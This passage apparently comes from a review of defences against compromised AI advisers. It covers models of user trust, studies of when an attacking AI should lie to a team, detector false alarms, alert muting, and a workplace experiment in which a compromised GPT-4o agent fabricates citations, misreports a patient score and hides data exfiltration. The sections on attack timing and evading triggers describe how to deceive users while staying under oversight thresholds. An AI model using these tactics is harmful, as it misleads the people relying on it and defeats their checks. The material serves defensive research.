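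These results are encouraging, but the researchers tested their model against weak alternatives. They removed some behavioural information from the earlier models so that all three models would use the same data. They also did not compare their model with simply predicting that trust had stayed the same since the last rating, which might have done quite well because most people's trust settled down.

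The model also fitted some people much better than others. Guo and Yang describe "oscillators", whose trust swung widely, and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low. Four participants reported almost no trust throughout. The researchers formed these groups partly by how badly the model predicted each person, so "oscillator" may mean little more than that the model fits someone poorly. A defence that relied on the model would need a fallback for people it fits poorly.

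Because failures weigh more than successes, the tally can also settle at an unhelpfully low level. If the adviser is right with probability p, predicted trust approaches

p × w_s / (p × w_s + (1 − p) × w_f)

With the weights in the example, the doctor's trust in an adviser that is right 80% of the time would end up at 0.67, so she would stop relying on it even if she was right only 70% of the time herself.

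Guo and Yang assume that the AI's reliability stays constant and that the person sees each result immediately. An attack breaks the first assumption because the AI's past results no longer predict its next answer well. A doctor who hears that someone has tampered with the AI may stop trusting it at once, but the model can't represent that news because it only tallies the AI's results.

The second assumption fails even more easily. Guo and Yang give the example of a home robot that reminds its owner of a medical appointment after the doctor has rescheduled it. The owner discovers the mistake on arriving at the surgery. The doctor in the running-average example would count an attack she did not notice as a success, and her trust would rise from 0.8 to 0.9. A defender who updated the model with the adviser's true results would predict that her trust was falling when it was rising.

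### What the timing simulation shows

Fan and colleagues used their running average to study when to attack. Their main simulation has ten tasks, an AI that is right 80% of the time and a person who is right 90% of the time. Two attacks produced the highest attack score, and further attacks left the score unchanged or lowered it, because the simulated person stopped relying on the AI. With two attacks, the best plan was to attack the first and last tasks, and the worst was to attack twice in a row.

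Because their attack score also counts ordinary mistakes, some attacks look harmful when they are not. Suppose the person's error rate is 0.1, the AI's is 0.2, and a successful attack causes a loss of 1. If nobody attacks and the person relies on the AI throughout, the average error over ten tasks is 0.20. Fan and colleagues' formulas then give the following results for a single attack:

| Attack | Calculation | Average error | Change from no attack |
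|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 × 0.2 / 10 | 0.20 | 0 |
| First task | (1 + 9 × 0.1) / 10 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Last task | (1 + 9 × 0.2) / 10 | 0.28 | +0.08 |

The attack on the first task makes the person slightly more accurate overall. It causes one bad decision, but it also makes them rely less on an AI that makes twice as many mistakes as they do. The score with the attack is 0.19, compared with 0.20 without it. A designer who saw only the 0.19 could mistake it for damage caused by the attack.

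The result reverses when the AI is the better decision-maker. If the person's error rate were 0.3, an attack on the first task would raise the average error to 0.37, compared with 0.28 for an attack on the last. Most of the harm would come from the nine tasks the attacker did not target. A hospital therefore needs to know how accurate its doctors are without the AI to determine which attack would do more harm.

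The figure of 0.19 also assumes that the person never returns to the AI after an early attack, even though every later answer is clean. Fan and colleagues assume the opposite when they explain why spaced attacks work, since the last attack succeeds only if the person has regained trust. If the person in the original example returned after doing one task alone, attacking the first task would give an average error of 0.27, almost the same as attacking the last, so the attacker would have little reason to wait. Spacing two attacks would still help the attacker, because attacking the first and last tasks would give 0.35, while attacking the last two would give 0.27.

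The analysis and the simulation also use different values of α. The analysis assumes a low α, so that a single error is enough to push trust below the threshold, and Fan and colleagues say a low value better reflects how people behave. The simulation uses 0.8, which gives most of the weight to the past.

To examine two attacks more closely, Fan and colleagues fixed the scores at 0.3 for an attacked task and 0.7 for a clean one. If nothing else affects trust, one attack lowers it from 0.8 to exactly 0.70, which is the threshold, so the person keeps relying on the AI and an immediate second attack would also succeed. The second attack would lower trust to 0.62. Clean tasks that score 0.7 could then raise trust toward 0.7 but never all the way back to it. The recovery the researchers describe must therefore come from something else in the simulation. Because these results are so close to the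 threshold, a small change to any of the settings could also alter them.

The missing baseline also affects the researchers' sensitivity tests. They report that attack scores fall as the AI or the person becomes more accurate, and conclude that accuracy makes the system more robust. It may, but the scores would fall even without an attack, because more accurate people and AI systems make fewer ordinary mistakes. The finding that easily satisfied people are more vulnerable is easier to explain, because their low threshold means they keep relying on the AI after seeing errors.

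The simulation gives designers good reason to test spaced attacks as well as frequent ones, but it does not support a rule such as "expect two attacks in every ten tasks".

### Attackers that learn a model of the person

Musaffar and colleagues tested trust models on people by giving the models to an attacker. They put 75 university students in 25 teams of three, and each team played 25 rounds of trivia with an AI assistant. In every round, the students chose a difficulty level, answered alone, saw the assistant's answer and discussed the question. Each student then divided points among the three players and the assistant according to whom they believed. The team kept the points given to whoever was right, and then saw the correct answer.

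For the first ten rounds, the assistant behaved normally and was right 75% of the time. For the last 15, it chose whether to lie or tell the truth with the aim of damaging the team. When it lied, it backed the player who had been most accurate so far, if that player was wrong in that round. The lie then had support from someone the team had good reason to believe.

Twelve teams faced an attacker that used a version of Guo and Yang's tally, which the researchers call the cognitive model. The other 13 faced one that used a small neural network trained on earlier games. The network predicted how the students would divide their points based on who was right in the current round and how often each player had been right in the previous five rounds.

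Average scores fell in both groups compared with the first ten rounds. The fall was statistically significant for the attacker with the learned model (p < 0.01) but not for the one with the cognitive model (p = 0.12). With only 12 teams, the cognitive-model attack may still have done harm. The attacker with the learned model also did significantly more harm than the one with the cognitive model (p < 0.05).

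The learned model predicted how people divided their points better than the cognitive model did. The cognitive model was worse at this than assuming that everyone received equal points, although it was slightly better than that assumption at predicting total scores. The tally therefore did poorly in a setting close to the one a defender cares about, where an AI's reliability suddenly drops. This may be partly because the model had to cover trust between people as well as trust in the AI.

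Better predictions may not fully explain the difference in harm, because the two attackers also differed in other ways. The learned attacker planned five rounds ahead to minimise the team's score. The cognitive attacker planned the whole game to widen the gap between the expected scores with and without the AI, and its objective also included a penalty that depended on its ratio of right and wrong answers.

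The experiment had no group that played all 25 rounds without an attack, so tiredness or boredom could have contributed to the lower scores. Harder questions are an unlikely explanation, because the teams chose a similar mix of easy, medium and hard questions before and during the attack. The experiment also did not include an assistant that lied at random. Any assistant that became less accurate would have lowered the teams' scores, so the study shows that an attacker with a trust model can do harm, but not how much of the harm came from using the model.

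Under the learned attacker, the students came to distrust the assistant, giving its answers fewer and fewer points as the attack went on. Musaffar and colleagues conclude that this distrust came too late to prevent serious harm, even though the students saw the correct answer after every round. Losing trust in the assistant also did not lead the students to shift their points towards their best player.

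The researchers also gave the game histories and chat logs to several language models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1, and asked them to divide the points. All of them did worse during the attack. Much newer models have replaced these, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

An attacker can also predict a person's choices without estimating trust. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) modelled human choices with recurrent neural networks, which can learn patterns in a sequence of choices. They used these models to create adversaries that steered people towards a chosen pattern of behaviour. The adversaries succeeded in tasks where people chose between actions, held back a response, or made decisions involving another person. None of these attacks relied on people trusting an AI adviser, so a defence that monitors only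 changes in trust could miss an attacker who steers people through the rewards or options they see.

Defenders may be able to audit reward schedules for signs of covert influence. *Attractor Inversion*, by George, Iyer and colleagues, proposes doing this by replacing large, opaque models of human choice with networks that have only four hidden units. These networks are small enough for researchers to map how an adversary moves people from one pattern of choice to another.

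A user model for a clinical adviser would have to work from more limited evidence, mostly the doctor's decisions to accept or reject its advice. Lu and colleagues show how an attacker could do this, and a defender could use the same method. They assume that a person is always in one of several hidden states of trust. Two sets of probabilities describe the person:

- The chance of moving from one state to another, given how confident people tend to be on the task and whether the attacker strikes.
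- The chance of accepting the AI's advice in each state, given the same two facts.

The attacker never sees the state, so it keeps a probability for each possible state and updates these probabilities after every acceptance or rejection. Before each task, it compares the expected value of attacking with that of waiting, looking two tasks ahead. A defender would have a harder job, because the attacker knows which tasks it has attacked and the defender usually does not.

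The method did well in simulations, but the tests favoured it. In the first, the simulated people behaved according to the same kind of hidden-state model that the attacker was trying to learn. In the second, each simulated person was either sceptical or trusting, and their willingness to accept advice never changed with experience. The attacker beat simple strategies against these people, which shows that it could exploit fixed differences between the two types, but the simulation did not test whether it could follow changes in trust.

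All the models that track trust reduce a person's experience with the AI to an overall level or state. But a doctor who has seen the adviser misread two skin lesions may distrust it on skin and still trust it on chest infections. Models based on memory can represent this difference. In instance-based learning, a model of how people decide from experience, each memory contains a situation, a decision and its outcome. The model gives the most weight to memories that are recent and similar to the new case, then predicts that the person will make the decision with the best weighted outcome.

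*Towards Neural Network based Cognitive Models of Dynamic Decision-Making by Humans* (Chen, Chirra and colleagues, 2024) replaced the fixed formulas in this approach with neural networks. One of its datasets came from 297 people who each judged whether 60 emails were phishing. Given each person's earlier emails, answers and results, the models predicted that person's later answers significantly better than the original formulas did. A fine-tuned language model was the most accurate and the hardest to interpret. Phishing resembles an attack on reliance because the sender tries to win misplaced trust, but the participants had no AI adviser, so the study did not test whether the models can predict reliance on one.

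### Does trust carry over from one task to the next?

In both the running average and the tally, each experience affects later trust. *When AI Persuades*, a study of adversarial explanations, seems to contradict this. Fan and colleagues found that whether the previous answer was right or wrong changed trust in the current explanation by about 0.01 points on a seven-point scale. Trust also declined over the session, but by only 0.005 points per task, or about 0.2 points over 40 tasks.

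Other experiments found clear effects of experience. In Srinivasan and Thomason's work, people's trust after one problem predicted how they used the AI's advice on the next. The students in the trivia game moved their points away from an assistant that kept misleading them. Participants in both experiments saw the correct answer each time, but Fan and colleagues describe no such feedback in the explanation study.

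Feedback could explain the difference. If people don't know that an answer was wrong, they have no reason to trust the next one less. Both trust models also predict that trust won't fall if the score reflects what the person noticed, because a convincing wrong answer then counts as a success. If feedback is the reason, the explanation study is evidence that many errors went unnoticed, but it doesn't show how people would have reacted to errors they recognised.

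Lu and colleagues' bird experiment complicates this account. They also describe no feedback about correct answers, yet errors on birds that people tend to feel sure about reduced later agreement with the model slightly more than other errors did. This suggests that people can notice some errors without feedback, as when someone who is certain that a bird is a gull sees the AI call it a sparrow. The experiment drew on earlier research in which people judged a model by how often it agreed with them on tasks they felt confident about.

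This could also explain why carryover was so weak in the explanation study. Participants trusted wrong answers much less on easy questions than on hard ones, so they probably recognised some of the easy errors. But an analysis that combines all wrong answers would mix those errors with many that nobody noticed. Comparing the tasks that followed an easy error with those that followed a hard one would help check this, but Fan and colleagues do not report doing so.

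The studies also measured different things. Judging by its sample question, the explanation study measured how much participants trusted the explanation for a particular question. Srinivasan and Thomason asked about trust in the AI, and Musaffar and colleagues recorded how many points people gave it. A person could lose faith in the AI as a whole and still find its next explanation convincing, so some of the apparent conflict may come from comparing trust in an explanation with trust in the AI.

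The analyses also use different predictors. Fan and colleagues tested whether the previous answer's correctness affected the next rating, while Srinivasan and Thomason used the person's own earlier rating. Someone who trusts AI in general tends to give high ratings on every task, so one rating can predict the next even if no single experience changes that person's trust. To show carryover, a study has to separate these stable differences between people from changes within the same person.

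None of these studies varied only the feedback, so feedback remains a likely explanation that nobody has tested directly. A suitable experiment would give two groups the same tasks and AI errors but show only one group the correct answers. It would ask participants separately about their trust in the AI and in each explanation, and record whether they accepted the AI's next answer. Until someone runs this experiment, designers have better grounds for updating a trust model with the errors a user could have noticed than with all the errors the AI made.

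## Deciding when the system should intervene

A hospital that can estimate how much a doctor trusts her AI adviser still has to decide when to interrupt her. An intervention is anything the defence does to change how a person checks the AI's advice, such as a warning, a pause or a counter-argument. A trigger is the rule that starts an intervention. Too few interventions let wrong answers through, but too many waste time and teach people to click past them.

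In simplified form, an intervention is worthwhile when

p × a × h × e > c

Here p is the probability that the AI's output is wrong, a is the probability that the person would accept a wrong output, and h is the harm from accepting it. The probability that the intervention makes the person catch the error is e, and c is the loss from interrupting, including the risk that the person rejects a correct answer. Each of the four common triggers reflects only some of these quantities.

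| Trigger | Tracks | What the system must measure | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated trust | a | The user's ratings, or behaviour that reveals their trust | Ratings are tedious to give, and high trust is appropriate when the AI is reliable |
| Risk of the action | h | How much harm the action could do and whether anyone can undo it | It fires on good and bad outputs alike, and misses harm that builds up from many small actions |
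| Signs of attack | p | Hidden text, altered files and other departures from normal | Attacks are rare, so most alerts are false, and a new kind of attack may leave no known sign |
| Signs of overload | a and e | How fast cases arrive, how long each takes, and perhaps gaze or stress | A rested person can also accept a wrong answer |

Risk is the easiest of these triggers to measure, because a designer can rate types of action in advance without knowing the user's state of mind. Trust is harder to measure, but it has the best experimental support.

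### Experiments with trust as the trigger

In Srinivasan and Thomason's five experiments, participants rated their trust in the AI after each of 30 problems, and the AI's behaviour depended on the latest rating. Laypeople with a degree answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed synthetic patients. Each condition had 30 laypeople or 20 doctors. Four of the experiments used a simulated AI, which had two versions. One stated confidence that matched its accuracy and was right 71% of the time. The other, used only by laypeople, was overconfident and right 64% of the time.

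The researchers counted trust below 5 as low and trust above 8 as high. They chose these thresholds after their preliminary study, in which doctors accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when trust was high and 8% otherwise.

| Intervention | Trigger | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation supporting the AI's answer | Trust below 5 | Laypeople and doctors | At low trust, under-reliance fell by 13–31%, total inappropriate reliance fell by 9–38% and accuracy rose by 10–19% |
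| Counter-explanation with reasons the answer might be wrong | Trust above 8 | Laypeople and doctors | At high trust, over-reliance fell by 10–23%, total inappropriate reliance fell by 19–36% and accuracy rose by 8–20% |
| Both kinds of explanation | Below 5 or above 8 | Laypeople and doctors, without the overconfident AI | Higher accuracy and lower total inappropriate reliance than either explanation alone |
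| "AI is thinking" message for 10 seconds before the advice | Trust below 5 | Laypeople, without the overconfident AI | No real improvement |
| Forced 10-second pause after the advice | Trust above 8 | Laypeople, without the overconfident AI | Less over-reliance and better accuracy |
| Both kinds of explanation, from a real language model | Below 5 or above 8 | Laypeople | At low and high trust, accuracy rose from 58.4% to 67.8% and total inappropriate reliance fell from 83.5% to 68.2% |

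Total inappropriate reliance is the over-reliance rate plus the under-reliance rate, so it can exceed 100%. The "up to 38%" figure is the best result for supporting explanations, which are designed to get distrustful people to rely on a useful AI again. For a defender worried about people accepting wrong answers, the 10–23% fall in over-reliance from counter-explanations is more relevant.

Doctors who saw supporting explanations on every case were less accurate than doctors who saw none. Counter-explanations helped less when they appeared every time than when they appeared only when trust was high. With the overconfident AI, people who always saw counter-explanations did worse at high-trust moments than people who never saw them. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people read counter-explanations less closely when they always appear.

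The pauses helped people who trusted the AI too much, but not those who trusted it too little. This makes sense because a trusting person can use the ten seconds to inspect the advice, while an "AI is thinking" message gives a distrustful person no new reason to believe it. The researchers did not test pauses on doctors. Participants who saw supporting explanations also had to wait 15 seconds before answering, so some of the explanations' effect may have come from the extra time.

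The size of these effects is uncertain for two other reasons. First, an intervention can change a person's later trust, which changes which of their later decisions count as low-trust or high-trust. The researchers therefore compared somewhat different sets of decisions across conditions, even though they assigned people to conditions at random. Second, when they calculated results person by person, most conditions had fewer than ten people with enough low-trust or high-trust decisions to measure over- or under-reliance.

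Another weakness, which Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge, is that the thresholds depend on how high trust is, not on whether the AI deserves it. If an AI adviser is right 95% of the time, a doctor who rates her trust in it at 9 may be well calibrated, but this trigger would interrupt her on every case.

None of the five experiments included an attacker. The AI's errors were either random or ordinary mistakes by a language model. In the experiment with a real model, Llama 3.1 8B answered each question ten times, and the system took its counter-explanation from an attempt that had reached the other answer. If all ten attempts agreed, the system had no counter-explanation to show. An attacker who could make the model consistently wrong would therefore disable the intervention when users needed it.

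### When users stop rating their trust

Asking people to rate their trust did not seem to distort the experiments. Over-reliance was 34.8% among people who gave ratings and 37.2% among people who did not. But those sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and a doctor asked for ratings over a year would probably start clicking the same number each time.

Srinivasan and Thomason therefore tried to infer trust from the interaction itself. They fitted five methods on 45 sessions and tested them on another 30.

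| Method | Correlation with reported trust | F1 for high trust | F1 for low trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy on the last five problems | 0.345 | 0.345 | 0.458 |
| AI's accuracy minus the user's own | 0.248 | 0.382 | 0.500 |
| Running average of the AI's successes and failures | 0.434 | 0.495 | 0.447 |
| The same average, weighted by the AI's confidence | 0.430 | 0.486 | 0.423 |
| Linear regression predicting each change in trust | 0.509 | 0.392 | 0.498 |

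An F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged moments that were high-trust with the share of high-trust moments that were flagged. A method that missed half of all high-trust moments and was wrong about half of those it flagged would score 0.5, and none of the five methods scored higher. The regression tracked trust best overall but was worse at spotting high trust than a simple running average, so a designer should judge a method by how well it spots the moments it has to detect.

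The problem would be harder for a deployed system because at least four of the five methods require information about whether the AI was right, which a hospital may not get for weeks, if ever.

These results rule out inferred trust as the only trigger, at least with data this simple. A system could still occasionally ask people to rate their trust. The errors in Guo and Yang's trust model grew only moderately when they asked for ratings every 25 trials instead of every two, although their AI's reliability never changed. The system could also ask only during risky decisions, where the answer might change what it does next. Between ratings, it could use its estimate of trust to add checks but never to remove them.

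Other researchers have used signals from the body to predict trust. *Multi-Modal Machine Learning for Early Trust Prediction in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) used facial images and skin response, a measure of sweating. Predictions based on data from three to six seconds before a decision were more accurate than those based on the last three seconds. If other studies find the same, a system would have time to intervene before the person decides. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) combined eye movements with heart activity, skin response and skin temperature to predict how much people trusted what they read. Both approaches require equipment that few workplaces have, and a doctor's pulse can rise for many reasons unrelated to the AI advising her.

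### Why most attack alerts are false

A trigger based on signs of attack does not require an estimate of what the user is thinking. Its main problem is that most alerts can be false when attacks are rare. Suppose an attacker has tampered with 1 in every 1,000 actions that an agent proposes, and a detector catches 90% of the tampered actions but wrongly flags 5% of the others. In 1,000 actions, it will raise an average of 0.9 correct alerts and about 50 false ones, so about 1 alert in 56 is real.

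Catching more attacks would barely help, because a detector that caught all of them would still raise about 50 false alarms for every real one. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%, or one false alarm in every 1,100 honest actions.

Someone who handles 100 actions a day would see about five alerts a day and a real one roughly every 11 working days. If she dismissed every alert unread, she would be right 98% of the time. Each harmless alert she investigates gives her another reason to skip the next one. If she came to ignore half of them, the system would stop at most 45% of attacks, even though the detector caught 90%. We can't calculate from these figures how quickly people would start ignoring alerts, but the weaker results from constant counter-explanations suggest that how often the system intervenes matters.

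An alert with only a 1-in-56 chance of indicating a real attack can still be worth acting on if the stakes are high. Suppose the user would accept 80% of attacked actions, a check would catch half of the ones the user would accept, and each check costs $2 of staff time.

| Possible loss | Expected saving from a check after an alert | Expected saving from a check without an alert | Sensible rule |
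|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $0.71 | Less than $0.01 | Do not interrupt |
| $2,000 | $14 | $0.08 | Interrupt after an alert |
| $100,000 | $708 | $4.21 | Always check |

Combining the detector with a risk rating removes many interruptions that would achieve little, which also keeps the remaining alerts effective. If frequent false alarms made users so inattentive that a check caught 5% of attacks instead of 50%, the saving on a $2,000 action would fall to $1.42, less than the check costs.

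### Managing an overloaded person's attention

Attackers can use false alarms deliberately. *An Introduction of System-Scientific Approaches to Cognitive Security* (Huang and Zhu, 2023) describes how Sony's security staff were busy with a flood of traffic in 2011 when they overlooked the theft of 77 million PlayStation customers' details. The paper calls this an informational denial-of-service attack, in which the attacker hides the real attack among many feints that exist only to trigger alerts.

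An earlier paper, *RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021), proposed a defence for the control rooms of industrial plants. When an operator starts inspecting an alert, the system makes up to three of the following alerts less noticeable, for example by muting their sound or showing them in a lighter colour. Alerts the operator doesn't inspect go into a queue for later.

Suppose an operator drops her current inspection whenever a new alert appears. Alerts arrive at random, one every 10 seconds on average, and each takes 15 seconds to inspect. She will finish only 22% of her inspections, because that is the chance that no new alert arrives within 15 seconds. If the system completely hides the next three alerts during each inspection, she will finish 93%, because only a fourth arrival would interrupt her. However, for every alert she inspects, the system hides three others from her in real time.

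In this model, the danger depends on the arrival rate multiplied by the inspection time. In the example, this product is 1.5. A designer can measure both the rate and the time from ordinary logs, without putting sensors on the operator. A rising product is a sign that the operator is falling behind, whether because of an attack or a normal busy period.

RADAMS learns by trial and error how many alerts to mute after each type of alert, using the estimated loss from unfinished inspections. In simulations, it reduced the expected loss by between 16% and 20%, depending on the type of alert. The best strategy in the main simulation was to mute three alerts every time, the maximum allowed. A fixed rule would have done just as well in that simulation, and muting four might have done better. When missed alerts caused larger losses, the best strategy varied more and muted fewer alerts after those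 of low importance.

The benefit of muting alerts disappeared when feints took few resources and made up more than 80% of the attacker's activity. The tests used a simulated operator whose efficiency fell according to a formula as alerts piled up. The results are a reason to try muting alerts with real operators, but they don't show how those operators would respond.

A system can also detect failing attention by tracking people's eyes. *ADVERT* (Huang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) proposed doing this as people read emails and highlighting the text when their attention drifts. It simulated the effect of highlighting using gaze recordings from 160 students, who each judged 12 emails, and reported that accuracy at recognising phishing would rise from 74.6% to at least 86%.

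The gain may come entirely from the way they measured it. A neural network estimated from the simulated eye movements whether each reader had judged the email correctly. In tests on real recordings, it had a sensitivity of 0.89 and a specificity of 0.21, which appears to mean that it recognised 89% of correct judgements but only 21% of wrong ones. For readers who were right 74.6% of the time, such a network would report an accuracy of

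0.746 × 0.89 + 0.254 × 0.79 = 0.86

It would give the same 86% without any highlighting. "Correct" also meant agreeing with the majority of the students, so a phishing email that fooled most of them would have counted as safe.

### Policies that learn when to help

A designer can let an algorithm learn which kind of help works instead of setting thresholds by hand. For example, a contextual bandit chooses one form of help based on the current case, then learns from the result. This method assumes that its choice will not affect later cases.

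*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces Modiste, a bandit algorithm that starts with no information about the user. For each case, it estimates the user's chance of error with each option, such as a model's prediction, several experts' opinions or no help. It usually picks the option with the lowest estimate but sometimes tries one it has less data on. In simulations, it did as well as the best single option when personalisation offered no advantage. A study with 80 people also found personalised policies useful in practice.

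Srinivasan and Thomason object that Modiste treats a person's response to each form of help as stable. Someone who has just made a mistake by following a model's prediction may treat the next prediction differently. Modiste's bandit algorithm can adjust as new results arrive, but it will adjust slowly if it learned the old pattern from many cases.

*Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) uses a bandit to indicate when a person should trust the AI. On data from earlier studies, following the indicator would have led to better results than the decisions people made. Because the test used recorded decisions, it could not measure how many people would have followed the indicator.

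Offline reinforcement learning can account for how help now affects later decisions, and it learns from existing records instead of experimenting on current users. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) first collected decisions from 142 people choosing exercises for others. The system gave them one of four types of help at random, including advice on request and explanations without a recommendation. The researchers then trained policies that accounted for the AI's uncertainty and how much each person enjoys thinking hard.

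In experiments with 316 and 964 people, the policy trained for accuracy led to significantly better decisions than any other kind of support. The policy trained to help people learn was much less reliable. It beat the accuracy policy only in the first experiment, and only among people who are less fond of demanding thought. Those people were also unlikely to ask for advice when it was optional, so a defence that waits for users to request help may miss many of them.

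Personalisation does not always justify its extra complexity. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (2025) compared personalised and general policies in an online tutoring system. The general policies appeared to produce similar results and could learn faster. Tutoring is a different task from checking AI advice, but designers should still test a personalised policy against the best single policy for everyone, rather than against a system that gives no help, which is much easier to beat.

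Bandits and offline reinforcement learning have different weaknesses under attack. A bandit can adjust to a new situation, but it has to try options on real users during the attack. An offline policy avoids those experiments but may do badly in situations missing from its records, including attacks if the records contain only honest errors. Both methods also need data on which decisions were correct. If an attack goes unnoticed, the policy will learn that the person did well without help and may offer less help.

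### How attackers can exploit the trigger

An attacker who knows the rule can try to avoid triggering an intervention. Srinivasan and Thomason's system does not intervene when trust is between 5 and 8. An attacker could cause an occasional harmless error to keep a doctor's trust at 8, then attack a case that matters. The doctor would still trust the adviser enough to accept some wrong answers, but the system would not show her a counter-explanation or make her pause.

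Pushing trust lower could be even better for the attacker. When trust falls below 5, the system supports the AI's answer with an explanation. GPT-4o wrote these explanations after being told to argue convincingly for a given answer, even if it was wrong. That worked well when most of the AI's answers were right, but on an attacked case the defence itself would give the doctor an adversarial explanation. A system that suspects an attack should therefore stop arguing for the AI's answers, however low the user's trust has fallen.

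Attackers can exploit similar gaps in other triggers. They can split a large payment into several small ones to stay below a risk threshold. An attacker who can trigger alerts at will can make the real ones harder to find. In the earlier example, 100 decoys that all set off the detector would reduce the share of real alerts from 1 in 56 to about 1 in 168. If the system responds to overload by muting alerts, the attacker can send a decoy, wait for the operator to start inspecting it and then launch the real attack while the next alerts are muted.

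Attackers can also watch how each person responds and then attack cautious users more often and careless users less often, as Huang and Zhu describe. The RADAMS simulations varied how often attacks came and how many were feints, but the simulated attacker did not change its timing in response to the defence.

A designer can limit the damage by setting a minimum level of checking that no trigger can reduce. The system would then check high-risk actions even when trust looks normal and the detector flags nothing, as when an attacker evades the trigger. A minimum does not protect against an attacker who floods the user with alerts, because each extra check takes more of that user's attention. The system also needs a limit on how often it interrupts someone. Once it reaches that limit, it should hold risky actions until a person has time to review them.

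## Choosing warnings, pauses and explanations that make people check

An interruption works only if the person stops to look and can tell what is wrong. A designer can interrupt with a warning, a pause, a counter-argument or a link to evidence, but researchers have tested most of these only on AI errors that no attacker caused. Li and colleagues' workplace experiment is an exception, because every participant worked with a compromised agent.

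### Three warnings tested under attack

Li and colleagues call their simulated workplace HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory). Each of the 303 participants worked with an agent based on GPT-4o for about 40 minutes on three tasks, all of which contained an attack. Depending on the task, the agent might invent citations, misreport a patient's score on a depression questionnaire, recommend a malicious software package or exaggerate a ride company's fare. The attacks succeeded in 98.9% of test runs with GPT-4o, so almost every participant had an attack to notice.

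Each participant saw one of three safeguards:

- A static disclaimer, which appeared once at the start.
- A persistent reminder, a small icon and warning beside every response.
- An interrupting alert, a dialog box that appeared after suspicious output and stopped the work until the participant acknowledged it.

After each task, participants said whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable. The researchers counted both "Yes" and "Unsure" as noticing. They counted an attack as identified only if the participant could also describe how it worked.

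Participants noticed something odd 8.6% of the time with the disclaimer, 20.0% with the reminder and 25.0% with the alert. They identified the attack 2.7% of the time with the disclaimer and 17.2% with the alert. The paper once calls these last two figures "perception" rates, but elsewhere gives 2.7% as the rate of correct identification.

The paper also reports two different splits of participants across the safeguards, with balanced groups of 101, 103 and 99 in the methods section and groups of 183, 60 and 60 in the results. The reported rates fit only the unequal split, and only as shares of tasks, although Li and colleagues describe them as shares of participants. For example, the disclaimer group's 8.6% matches 47 of the 549 tasks its 183 members completed, but no whole number of people out of 183 gives that percentage. Random assignment to three equal groups would almost never produce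 such an uneven split, so the groups may have differed in more than the warning they saw.

If the groups were otherwise similar, the 16-point gap between the disclaimer and the alert is too large for chance to explain. The gap between the reminder and the alert is nine tasks out of 180, which chance could easily produce. The experiment therefore gives good reason to replace a one-time disclaimer, but little reason to prefer an alert to a reminder based on noticing alone.

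The alert may also have inflated the noticing rate. A dialog box about suspicious output is unusual, so some people may have answered "Yes" because they remembered the box. Every task contained an attack, so we can't tell how often the alert would have made people suspicious when there was no attack. The identification rate is better evidence, unless the alert's wording revealed the answer.

### Making the check easy

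The benefit of the alert varied greatly between tasks.

| Task | What the participant had to check | Noticed with the disclaimer | Noticed with the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Whether the cited sources were real | 9.8% | 50% |
| Cover letter | An odd spelling in the letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Trip planning | The competitor's true fare | 7.9% | 15% |
| Email | Whether the agent had sent private data and deleted the message | 9.3% | 15% |

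Li and colleagues explain the pattern by verification cost, the time and effort a person needs to check whether an output is right. After an alert, a person can spot a strange spelling in seconds, but checking a fare requires leaving the agent and looking it up. In the email task, the attack removed the evidence, so even a diligent participant may have had nothing to find.

This explanation is plausible, but Li and colleagues did not measure how much effort checking took or vary it within a task. The 60 people in the alert group did three tasks each, and about 20 people did each task, so the difference between web search and email is roughly ten people against three. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites stronger support for the general idea. Across five earlier studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took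 less effort than doing the task alone.

An easy check helps only if people think to do it. In the medical task, the agent misreported the score of a nine-question form. Participants could have caught the error by adding up nine small numbers, but few noticed the attack. An alert for this task could show the nine answers and their total, and an alert for the email task could open the mail server's record of sent messages.

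### Six ways people miss an attack

From participants' comments, Li and colleagues identified six patterns of thinking that lead people to miss attacks:

- **Task-focused tunnelling.** People concentrate on finishing the job and have no attention left for security.
- **Partial verification.** People check the first few outputs and trust the rest. One student "only checked the first few things".
- **Utility override.** People accept a known risk because the agent saves them so much work.
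- **Transparency preference.** People see a warning as the mark of a well-run system and trust it more.
- **Algorithmic adherence.** People assume that an agent that performs well is also safe, and hand their judgement over to it.
- **Vigilance degradation.** People check less after a run of good experiences.

Li and colleagues propose that the patterns reinforce one another. They suggest that people check a useful agent less, trust it more because they see no trouble, and eventually stop judging its work at all. The experiment can't confirm this sequence, because each person completed only three tasks. The six patterns are a useful list of problems to design against, but the paper doesn't count how many participants showed each one, so designers can't tell which is most common.

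Participants with advanced IT or coding expertise noticed fewer attacks than everyone else with the disclaimer (6.8% against 9.6%), the reminder (18.4% against 21.5%) and the alert (22.2% against 26.5%). In the task with the malicious software package, experts never noticed the attack, while others noticed it 8.1% of the time. Li and colleagues call this the "expert's paradox" and suggest that experts judge the quality of the agent's output but trust how the agent works.

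The differences between experts and others are small. In the disclaimer group, experts noticed the attack in 14 of 207 tasks and others in 33 of 342, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference by education was clearer. People with a master's degree or doctorate noticed 4.6% of attacks, while others noticed 10.7% (p = 0.0028). However, education was one of ten factors the researchers examined, and it is not the same as expertise in the task.

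Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found that more skilled programmers were better at catching a coding agent's mistakes. They asked 36 people to complete six Python tasks with the agent, with no attacker involved. In two of the tasks, the agent's code was wrong but passed the automatic checks. Beginners found and fixed 16.7% of these defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part, so the percentages are uncertain.

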